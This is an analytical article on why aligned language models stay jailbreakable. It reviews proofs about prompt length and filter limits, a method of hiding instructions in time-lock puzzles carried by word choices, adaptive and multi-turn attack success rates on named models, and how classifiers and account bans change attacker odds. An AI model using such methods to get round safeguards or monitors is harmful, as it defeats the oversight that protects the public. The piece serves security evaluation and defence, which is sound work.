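| Initial weight w | Repeated attempts for an even chance | Sentences that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 693 | 3 |
| One in a million | 693,000 | 4 |
| One in a billion | 693 million | 6 |
| One in a trillion | 693 billion | 7 |

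If P₋ is made a million times rarer, an attacker needs a million times as many repeated attempts, but a prompt only about three sentences longer. If the assumptions hold, training that makes a behaviour very rare therefore protects well against repeated attempts but poorly against a well-chosen prompt.

Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to two common defences. If the developer puts fixed instructions in front of every prompt, the sufficient length grows in proportion to their length. If the system generates n replies and returns the best-behaved one, the sufficient length grows by log(n)/d. Shorter prompts may also work, so the theorems don't prove that either defence forces an attacker to write more.

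The theorem depends mostly on the mixture assumption. If a model ignores its prompt and each sentence it produces has a one in a million chance of being harmful, the harmful behaviour has a non-zero probability, yet no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no component that stays harmful from one sentence to the next. The theorem may also fail for a model that can disregard bad text in its prompt or return to good behaviour partway through a conversation. The paper's abstract refers to any behaviour with a finite probability, so its claim is broader than the theorem unless it is read with the framework's assumptions.

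An experiment on Llama 2 13B chat gave the theory some support. Wolf and colleagues trained another copy of the model to be disagreeable, used it as a stand-in for P₋, and fed its sentences to the original. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the number they had estimated from the fitted values of w and d. A standard set of instructions delayed the change by about one sentence. The value of d was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

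The proof constructs the prompt by drawing sentences from P₋, so the attacker needs a source of such sentences. One is easy to find for a personality trait like disagreeableness, but an attacker with a source that reliably gives the harmful answer to a dangerous technical question would already have what they want. The method helps with such a question only if bad behaviour on easier subjects is enough to shift the model on the dangerous one, which the experiment did not test. Wolf and colleagues mention that a limit on prompt length could in theory be a safeguard, but with the values in the table, the limit would have to be a few sentences, too short for most uses of a language model.

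### What training on harmful text leaves behind

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) begins with the training data. It divides each prompt into a concept, its subject, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query.

Their first theorem concerns the model before safety training. It measures the gap between the model's replies and those in the world it learned from on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a share h of the training prompts concerns harmful subjects, then with high probability

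average gap on harmful prompts ≤ (1/h) · (average gap on the training data + a term that shrinks with more data)

If the bracket is 0.001 and h is 1%, the gap on harmful prompts is at most 0.1, so the model reproduces harmful material closely. If h is 0.01%, the limit is 10, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit only for harmful subjects that are reasonably common in the data.

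The second theorem concerns the model after safety training, and assumes that the training leaves the harmful replies possible. For a given concept with n possible replies, the probabilities of all the replies together form a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The point lies in the harmful zone if the harmful replies have a total probability of at least t, in which case an attacker needs about 1/t attempts to see one. Su and colleagues then assume that the attacker can find a wording that moves the point by a distance of up to ε towards the harmful zone. The probability that the attacker can jailbreak the model is at least

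1 − g · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and a is larger when more of the possible replies are harmful. The factor g measures how heavily training concentrates models at any point outside the attacker's reach, compared with an even spread over the whole space. If g is not too large, the lower bound approaches 100% as n grows, because Φ approaches 1.

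But safety training is meant to concentrate models in the safest part of the space. If 1 − Φ is 0.001, the result guarantees a jailbreak with at least 99% probability when g is 10, but guarantees nothing when g is 1,000. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the result fails if training puts the models in an extremely safe area. They do not measure g for a real model.

The 99% in this example is the chance that training produces a model that this attacker can jailbreak on this concept, not the success rate per attempt. The theorem assumes that the attacker can find the right wording, so it cannot show how hard that wording is to find.

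Su and colleagues used their analysis to design a change to safety training, which lowered the average ASR over 11 kinds of test from 42% to 37% on HarmBench and from 28% to 21% on 100 AdvBench requests. The theorem does not give a number to compare with these results.

### An input for every output

Jiang and Haghtalab prove a different kind of existence result: for almost any settings of a transformer's parameters, every output has some input that produces it. A layer in such a network adds the result of a calculation to its own input,

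g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

where LN rescales x to a limited size. To get a chosen output y, the input must satisfy x = y − f(LN(x)). Since LN keeps the input of f within bounds, the right-hand side always stays within a certain distance of y. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous function that maps a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. That point is the required x, and the same argument applies to each layer in turn.

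However, x is a list of numbers inside the network, while a user can only choose among a finite set of tokens, so the theorem does not directly cover text prompts. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated it on GPT-2 by finding internal inputs that made the model output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which it could not have seen in training. They had to know the sentence in advance, and an attacker who already has the full text of a harmful answer gains nothing by making a model repeat it. But Jiang and Haghtalab point out that many attacks only need to force a compliant opening, after which the model supplies the rest.

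*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) defines "refusal-escape directions" as small changes to a harmful request that move a model from refusing to answering while the model still represents the request as harmful. In its experiments, adding tokens could expose such directions. This brings the theory closer to real attacks, but a direction in a continuous space is usable in an attack only if it corresponds to actual text.

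### Limits on filters outside the model

Even if the model itself always has some chance of answering, a filter could block the prompt or the reply. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no such filter can be complete. Part of their case comes from Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore cannot correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. A filter could also block every program it cannot verify, but it would then block many harmless ones too.

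Their second argument concerns disguised replies. Suppose a model can apply any reversible transformation, such as encryption, to its answer, and the user knows how to undo it. For any two strings of text, some reversible transformation turns one into the other. A filter that checks only the output therefore cannot distinguish a harmless string from a harmful one in disguise, and to be consistent it must permit everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model carries out the transformation accurately and does not refuse. It does not cover a filter that checks the prompt together with the reply.

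A user can also ask for harmless parts of a harmful answer in separate conversations and combine them. No filter that examines one conversation at a time can prevent this. In the most extreme case that Glukhov and colleagues consider, the filter permits only two replies, and the user recovers a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 exchanges, and the model would have to work from exactly the same text every time. In more realistic cases, the user must know how the parts fit together, which may be the knowledge they lack. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely on measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

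### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter that checks every request has to be cheap to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can be a fatal weakness. They use a time-lock puzzle, a piece of cryptography that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. To open it, a computer must calculate

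r^(2^t) mod n

by squaring a number t times in a row, and extra processors do not speed this up. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two prime numbers whose product is n, which gives them a shortcut. If t is a billion and n is 2,048 bits long, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

The attacker puts a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. Language models choose words at random, so a text whose word choices encode an encrypted message looks like any other generated text. The guarded model decodes the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. If the cryptography is sound, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

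Ball and colleagues prove that a jailbreak exists, and is easy to make, for a model they designed to look for hidden puzzles and carry out what it finds. They concede that this behaviour is contrived. Their proof shows that some models cannot be protected by a fast prompt filter, but not whether any deployed model is one of them. They defend the construction by noting that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

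Ball and colleagues also prove that output filters can fail, even filters that run for longer than the model. Their proof uses replies whose harm stays hidden until something in the outside world does the equivalent of solving a puzzle. This might describe a business plan with consequences nobody can foresee, but it fits less well when a user asks for instructions they can read, because a filter can read them too.

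Neither proof covers a filter that uses the model's internal workings. The time-lock argument also does not cover a prompt filter with as much computing power as the model, though Ball and colleagues reply that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the model. Variants in which the attacker and the model share a key, or the model publishes one, also defeat more powerful prompt filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

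### Newer results on rewriting and selecting

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rewriting program cannot simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites and make every result safe. Suppose each prompt has a harm score and is safe if that score is below a threshold τ. The program leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those with scores just below τ. Because similar prompts must get similar rewrites, it must also leave unchanged a prompt on the edge of the safe region, which is not safe because its score is exactly τ.

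This basic version guarantees only a borderline failure. A stronger version shows that a whole region of prompts remains unsafe if the harm score rises steeply enough beyond the edge. Bhatt and colleagues verified their proofs by computer, but this does not show that the assumptions describe real systems. The theorem does not cover a filter that blocks some prompts and passes others, because such a filter makes a sudden jump at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues state that it also does not cover safety training or output filters. They show separately that, for finite sets of prompts, a fully safe defence must give at least two different prompts the same rewrite. Sending every harmful request to the same refusal meets this requirement with little loss to the defender.

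Similarly, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that when a model represents instructions and other text in the same way, no mechanism inside that pipeline can eliminate all prompt injection failures.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) combines the arguments about training and filtering. It argues that a minimum rate of harm must remain if training makes harmful replies less likely but not impossible, and if a filter can query the model only a limited number of times. This can hold only for filters that have to return one of the model's replies, since a filter that always returned a fixed refusal would do no harm. Even then, the minimum may be negligible. If a filter chooses among 64 replies and each has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, it has to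 return a harmful reply only when all 64 are harmful, which has a probability of 10^−128.

Dutt and colleagues measured much higher rates. Their filter looked for suspicious keywords and picked the reply with the lowest risk score. They also used a keyword test to decide which replies counted as harmful. With the 120-billion-parameter model Nemotron-3-Super, 24% of the returned replies were harmful when the filter had one candidate to choose from, 12% when it had 16 and 9% when it had 64. The slow decline probably reflects harmful content that the filter did not detect, and the rate was still falling at 64 candidates, so these results are weak evidence of a true minimum.

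### Why existence does not set a price

The results about filters all assume that the system remains useful. A system that refuses everything has p = 0 for every request. Glukhov and colleagues describe a less drastic system that permits only inputs and outputs the provider has approved in advance, but this reduces the model to little more than a large lookup table. In practice, a provider has to choose how much usefulness to give up for a given reduction in p, and the theorems do not quantify that tradeoff.

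The theoretical arguments also don't establish the minimum work needed for a successful attack on a deployed model. Wolf and colleagues come closest with their formula for prompt length, but it doesn't measure the work of finding the prompt. A real minimum would have to hold for every possible search method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Jiang and Haghtalab caution that even a proof that finding jailbreaks is hard in the worst case would offer little protection, because an attacker only needs jailbreaks to be easy to find for some harmful requests. They add that the number of jailbreaks people have found suggests that a lack of computing power rarely stops attackers.

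## Why stronger attackers move the measured limit

An experiment tests only the prompts that one attack produces, unlike an existence proof, which covers every possible prompt. An ASR@N curve therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. For example, two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini produced different curves, which crossed by the fifteenth attempt.

The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that p stays the same. If the attacker learns from failures, each attempt has its own probability, and

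chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, starts at 0.1%. An attacker who only repeats the request has about a 1% chance of success within ten attempts. If every failure taught the attacker enough to double p, the tenth attempt would have a 51% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in all ten would be 72%. Few real attacks would improve so steadily, but even slow learning can matter more than a large number of blind repeats.

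An attacker can also switch methods. Suppose one method can never break 10 of 100 test requests, another can never break 8, and only 2 requests resist both. Separately, the methods have ceilings of 90% and 92%, but an attacker who uses both has a ceiling of 98%. With unlimited attempts, adding a method can raise the ceiling but never lower it. Even a genuine ceiling under random variation is therefore only a lower bound on what a more resourceful attacker could reach.

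### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Developers often test a new defence on a fixed collection of known attack prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

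In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and used the most promising prompts to propose new ones. In one version, it also used the scores to train the model that wrote the prompts. More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in an online competition. The researchers checked the successes by hand, because a program that searches for high scores may find ways to fool the judge instead of breaking the defence.

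Best-of-N sampling had overcome circuit breakers, one of the 12 defences, on 52% of HarmBench requests with 10,000 attempts at each. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker reached 100% against the same defence. The two experiments were not designed to match, so the difference does not measure exactly how much learning adds, but it does show that the curve's slow rise near 52% did not mark the defence's limit.

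Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. One defence against prompt injection runs an AI agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and treats any action the agent repeats as suspicious. An automated search got past this defence 76% of the time without information about its design, and 95% of the time with full information.

These results are stronger evidence about the statistical ceiling than about the practical one. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take. In the tests of separate filters, the attacking program also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a commercial provider has no reason to reveal. The best filter in those tests still failed 71% of the time.

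In a smaller experiment, reported in *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker could see earlier replies and change its approach, while the defender began each exchange with no memory of the last. The success rate was 0–1% when the researchers counted only the attacker's first turn, so a test that stopped there would have made the defenders look nearly unbreakable.

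### Success for a given amount of computing

ASR@N counts all attempts equally, but they can take very different amounts of computation. Changing a few letters at random takes almost none, whereas some attacks run another language model or a long numerical search before sending a prompt. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) therefore compares attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

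They tested four kinds: numerical optimisation of the prompt, rewriting by a language model that refines its own work, selection from many samples, and genetic search, which changes and recombines earlier prompts. For each one, they fitted a saturating exponential to the rise in an attack success score. In its simplest form, this curve is

score = L · (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where C is the amount of computing, L is the level the curve approaches, and C₀ sets how quickly it gets there. When C equals C₀, the score is at 63% of L, and at three times C₀ it is at 95%.

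An attack's efficiency and its fitted limit are separate quantities. Suppose one attack has L = 60% and C₀ = 1, and another has L = 90% and C₀ = 10.

| Computing used | Fast attack (L = 60%) | Slow attack (L = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 9% |
| 10 | 60% | 57% |
| 30 | 60% | 86% |

A tester who stopped at 10 units would rank the fast attack first and might take 60% for the model's limit.

Wang and colleagues found that attacks in which a language model rewrites the prompt were usually the most successful for a given amount of computing, ahead of numerical optimisation. To find out why, they compared single steps of the two approaches from the same starting state, and the rewriting steps made more progress. The rewritten prompts also tended to look less suspicious. Attacks typically succeeded more easily on requests for misinformation than on other harmful requests, so measured success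 also depends on the test set.

A fitted L is weak evidence of a real ceiling because a saturating exponential always levels off, just as a power law always ends at 100%. L also describes only the attack that produced the data. A new kind of attack would have its own L, which could be higher.

Defenders can also spend computing power on adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model during training and teaches it to resist those attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computing power, and that in every model they studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained from adversarial training. They also saw signs that adversarial training might eventually give defenders the advantage in larger models.

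### When the target is more capable than the attacker

An attacker's skill matters as well as effort. Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, studied this by having 22 language models attack 29 others, in more than 600 pairs. They used four attacks that imitate human testers, with 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

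More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For a given target, the ASR followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k · gap + c)))

Here gap is the attacker's capability minus the target's, k sets how steep the curve is, and c sets its position. Each equal drop in the gap divides the odds of success by the same factor. For example, if an attacker breaks half the requests on an equally capable target and each step divides the odds by three, the ASR falls from 50% to 25%, 10% and then 3.6%. A stronger attack shifts the curve, which changes the success rate at a given gap.

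Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast that human attackers may become ineffective against future models if the relationship holds. They represented a human attacker by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, while the scores of new models keep rising.

This forecast is uncertain, partly because an exam score is an indirect measure of the ability to manipulate a model. Some early Llama models also did not fit the general pattern, so a target's resistance does not depend on capability alone. The curve approaches zero without reaching it, so even a large gap does not imply a statistical ceiling. It also describes only 25 attempts, and a patient attacker may make many more.

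The evidence about human attackers is mixed. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers broke every scenario in a selected set of scenarios and defences, while an automated search broke 69%. However, the human figure is for a large group, and a scenario counted as broken if anyone in the group broke it. The competition also tested 2025 models, whereas the forecast is about more capable ones. The UK AI Security Institute reported that experts needed more time to break some models, which fits the forecast.

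Attacks could keep working even if the forecast is right about unaided people, because people can have a language model write the prompts. As those models improve, the gap between attacker and target may stay small. Panfilov and colleagues warn that better open-weight models make existing systems easier to attack, because a deployed model's capability stays fixed while the attacker's rises. A model that looked safe at release could therefore become easier to jailbreak later.

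### Which attacks still work on newer models

Franco's study of three Anthropic models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, shows how much success rates can differ between attacks on the same model. The attackers were open-weight models with 27 or 32 billion parameters, so they were probably much less capable than their targets, but they still obtained harmful answers.

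Fixed disguises had almost stopped working. These encode a request, split it up or put it in a stock format such as a role-play or an encyclopedia article. Franco tried six of them on every request, for 46,956 attempts per model, and confirmed 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if each success came from a different request, the disguises worked on only 1.0% and 0.2% of the 7,826 requests, while the branching search worked on 8.5% and 5.0%. The disguises' low average success rates do not show how they would perform over thousands of attempts per request.

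Franco concludes that the remaining risk comes almost entirely from adaptive attacks. The persuasion results suggest that part of it doesn't depend on feedback from the target. The persuasion attack uses a language model to reword each request once, without feedback, yet on Fable 5.1 it came within about one percentage point of the branching search. Around half of the branching search's successes on the two Fable models also came at its first step, when it had little or no feedback.

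The advantage over fixed disguises may therefore come more from writing a new argument for each request than from studying refusals. Feedback probably mattered more on the other two models. The branching search succeeded about three times as often as persuasion on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5, though it also sent more prompts per request.

The rates also depend on how many of the five judges had to agree. The table combines results from the branching search and persuasion, the two attacks that Franco ran in full on all three models.

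| Judges who had to call a reply harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 4 of 5 (Franco's rule) | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule. Opus 4.8's rate is more than seven times lower under the strictest rule than under the most lenient, mainly because one judge was much stricter than the rest. The panel reviewed only replies that an automated scorer had already flagged, so it could remove false successes but not recover missed ones.

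The newer attacking model may explain some of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success everywhere. Instead, the branching search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The change of attacker therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though the new attacker could still be especially good at persuasion. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

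An overall rate is a poor estimate of how often an attacker who cares about only one subject will succeed. With the two attacks combined, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers in 45.6% of tests on psychological manipulation. On exploit development, Opus 4.8 had a rate of 21.9%, while neither attack had a confirmed success against either Fable model within its small budget.

### Single prompts and longer conversations

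In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. They work at Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. Their study, published in May, covers 15 commercial models, all older than the ones Franco tested. They tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks. The table shows some of the results.

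| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe in the single-turn test, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about half, so a customer who knew only the model's name would not know which rate to expect.

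Success rates depended much more on the model than on the style of conversation. Averaged across all 15 models, they ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each of the five styles, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. A single average for "multi-turn attacks" is therefore a poor guide to any particular model's vulnerability.

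Attacks on all three Amazon Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. If two attackers start with the same prompts, the one who may continue after a refusal should do at least as well as the one who must stop. The lower success rate therefore suggests that the tests differed in more than the number of turns. Conley and Chang used a separate collection of attacks for each test, with different mixes of subjects, and chose many of the prompts because they were likely to succeed. The gap between a model's two scores thus reflects both the longer conversation and the different test set.

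Extra attempts may also account for some of the increase on the other models. Ten independent attempts, each with GPT-5.4's single-turn success rate of 2.7%, would give a 24% chance of at least one success, close to its multi-turn rate. To measure how much the attackers gained from adapting, testers would need to give a non-adaptive attacker the same requests and number of prompts.

Small differences in the multi-turn ranking are unreliable too. With 466 attacks, a measured rate of 11% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and seven of the models scored between 11% and 16%. The larger differences, such as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, far exceed that margin.

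Franco and Cisco both tested models without the filters and monitoring that a finished product may add. Their attackers could learn from each refusal without losing their accounts.

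## How classifiers and account bans change the odds

Refusal training is only one layer of protection in a finished product. An input classifier, a separate program trained to recognise harmful requests, can block a prompt before the model answers it. An output classifier can cut off a reply while the model is still writing it. Other software checks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations, and the provider may then restrict or ban the account.

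Refusal training and classifiers lower p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Account bans limit how many attempts the attacker gets, without changing p.

### When layers multiply protection

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of getting past each of three layers. If the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all three with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. Without that assumption, the chance is

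P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first did) × P(third fails, given that both did)

If every prompt that gets past one layer also gets past the others, the last two factors equal 1 and the attack succeeds 5% of the time, as it would against a single layer. Even if only 1% of prompts get past every layer, the attack succeeds at least 1% of the time, which is 80 times the rate given by the simple product.

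Layers tend to share failures when developers train them on the same examples. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes training the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. The card also reports the share of harmful test examples that the monitoring system flagged from the prompt, from the reply, and overall. If "overall" means that either check raised a flag, readers can use these figures to test roughly whether the two checks fail independently.

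| Domain | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged from the reply | Flagged overall | Expected overall if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

In both domains, the system missed about four times as many examples as it would have if the two checks failed independently. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the reply check caught less than one extra example in a hundred. The overlap is unsurprising because both checks belong to the same system and OpenAI chose difficult examples. The figures don't measure how much the monitor's failures overlap with the model's own.

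Multiplying the layers' miss rates also requires that each layer can block an attack by itself. Many systems instead use a cascade, in which a的 second classifier examines only the conversations flagged by a first one that uses less compute. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches about 94%, fewer than either stage alone. Developers accept this because a cascade saves compute, and they set the first stage to flag conversations on slight suspicion so that it misses few attacks.

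### How a ban limits repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to a ban with probability d, and otherwise fails without consequence. To succeed on attempt k, the attacker must first make k − 1 attempts that bring neither a success nor a ban. The chance of this is (1 − p − d)^(k−1) · p. Adding up these chances for N planned attempts gives

chance of success on one account = p/(p + d) · (1 − (1 − p − d)^N)

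As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the chance of success approaches p/(p + d). The table shows the effect for p = 0.1%.

| Planned attempts | No bans | d = 1% | d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% | 2.0% |

If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned (d = 5%), an account lasts about 20 attempts on average, so an attacker who plans 10,000 attempts does almost no better than one who plans 100. The limit on the attacker's chance of success has the same form as p/(p + f), the share of breakable requests that a test records when a judge's first false flag can end the run.

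The limit for a whole test set is the average of p/(p + d) over its requests. The earlier set of three requests, with p = 10%, 0.1% and 0, had a ceiling of 67%. If the attacker gets one account per request and d = 5%, the ceiling falls to 23%. Bans can therefore impose a ceiling below 100% even when every request has a positive p.

The formula holds only if a ban takes effect before the next attempt. If a provider reviews accounts once a day and an attacker can send 1,000 prompts a day, the attacker has a 63% chance of success before the first review. A ban also does not remove any answer the attacker already has.

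Providers cannot simply ban every account at its first flag, because most of their users are innocent. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary requests at random, an innocent user who sends 1,000 requests has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. The value of d is therefore usually lower than the chance that a classifier notices an attempt.

OpenAI describes several responses short of a ban, including extra monitoring, stricter blocking and loss of access to the most sensitive capabilities. With GPT-6 Astra, it also treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively. This lowers p during the series of attempts. If p is 0.1% for the first ten attempts and 0.01% after that, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 1.9% chance of success, compared with 9.5% if p had stayed at 0.1%.

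### Why fresh accounts turn the ceiling into a price

An attacker who can open a new account after every ban can keep trying. Each attempt still succeeds with probability p, so the average number of attempts before a success is 1/p, or 1,000 when p = 0.1%, with or without bans. If d = 5%, the attacker also loses an average of d/p = 50 accounts along the way. If an attempt costs c and an account costs a, the average cost of one success is

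(c + a · d)/p + a

The risk of a ban adds an average of a · d to the cost of each attempt, where a is the cost of a new account and d is the chance that an attempt gets the account banned. If an account costs as much as 100 attempts and d is 5%, each attempt becomes six times as expensive. Bans limit the chance of success on a single account, but an attacker who keeps replacing banned accounts can still bring that chance close to 100% at a higher cost.

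Limiting the supply of accounts restores the ceiling. In the same example, an attacker who can obtain only five accounts has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding. Identity checks can limit the supply, but developers mainly use them to control access to less restricted versions of their models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for the less restricted Mythos.

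Bans have a greater effect when the attacker needs many answers. The chance of getting m successes on one account before a ban is (p/(p + d))^m. Suppose a universal jailbreak works 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and each request carries a 5% risk of a ban (d = 0.05). The attacker has a 95% chance of getting one answer but only a 7% chance of getting 50. If the risk per request is 0.1%, the chance of getting 50 rises to 95%, so the protection from bans depends on the provider detecting a jailbreak that already works.

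OpenAI relies on this reasoning in its threat models. It expects that someone seeking to cause severe biological harm would need repeated help with problems, and that serious cyberattacks would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each of 100 exchanges had an independent 95% chance of getting past the safeguards, all 100 would succeed only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak undermines the independence assumption, because a method that works on one exchange will probably work on the next.

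### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues introduced the first version in 2025, after red teamers had spent thousands of hours attacking the design to find its weaknesses. It used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

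That version refused 0.38% of requests in ordinary use and increased computing costs by 23%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that the refusals and added computing costs made it hard to deploy, and that further testing found two kinds of attack that evaded it.

Their first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt and checks it repeatedly as the model writes. The proof by Glukhov and colleagues about disguised replies does not cover this kind of filter. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so they next put a smaller classifier in front of it, which cost about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic.

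The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe. As the protected model writes, it produces many internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange appears. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

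final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The savings follow from how much traffic each stage handles. If running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first cascade takes about 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the version with the probe, which sends 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, takes about 0.055. This is an eightfold reduction from the first cascade, matching the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

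The probe also makes the layers of defense more independent. On about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red teaming, its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and a classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Ball and colleagues' proof that fast prompt filters can fail does not apply to the probe, because the probe uses the model's internal workings.

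To compare the systems, Anthropic gave red teamers eight target questions about such weapons and asked them to find a universal jailbreak. The researchers used a language model to grade each answer against a list of topics. They recorded a high-risk vulnerability if a single jailbreak produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

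| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

(The older pair is a newer implementation of the 2025 design, which is why its refusal rate is below 0.38%.)

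The evidence that the final system costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell from 0.019 per thousand attempts for the older pair to 0.005 for the final system, but the second figure is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as easy to break as the older pair, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the bounty and the questions partway through.

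These rates are not estimates of p either, because red teamers learn as they go and many of their attempts are experiments. Once they find a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it with a far higher chance of success than one in 198,000.

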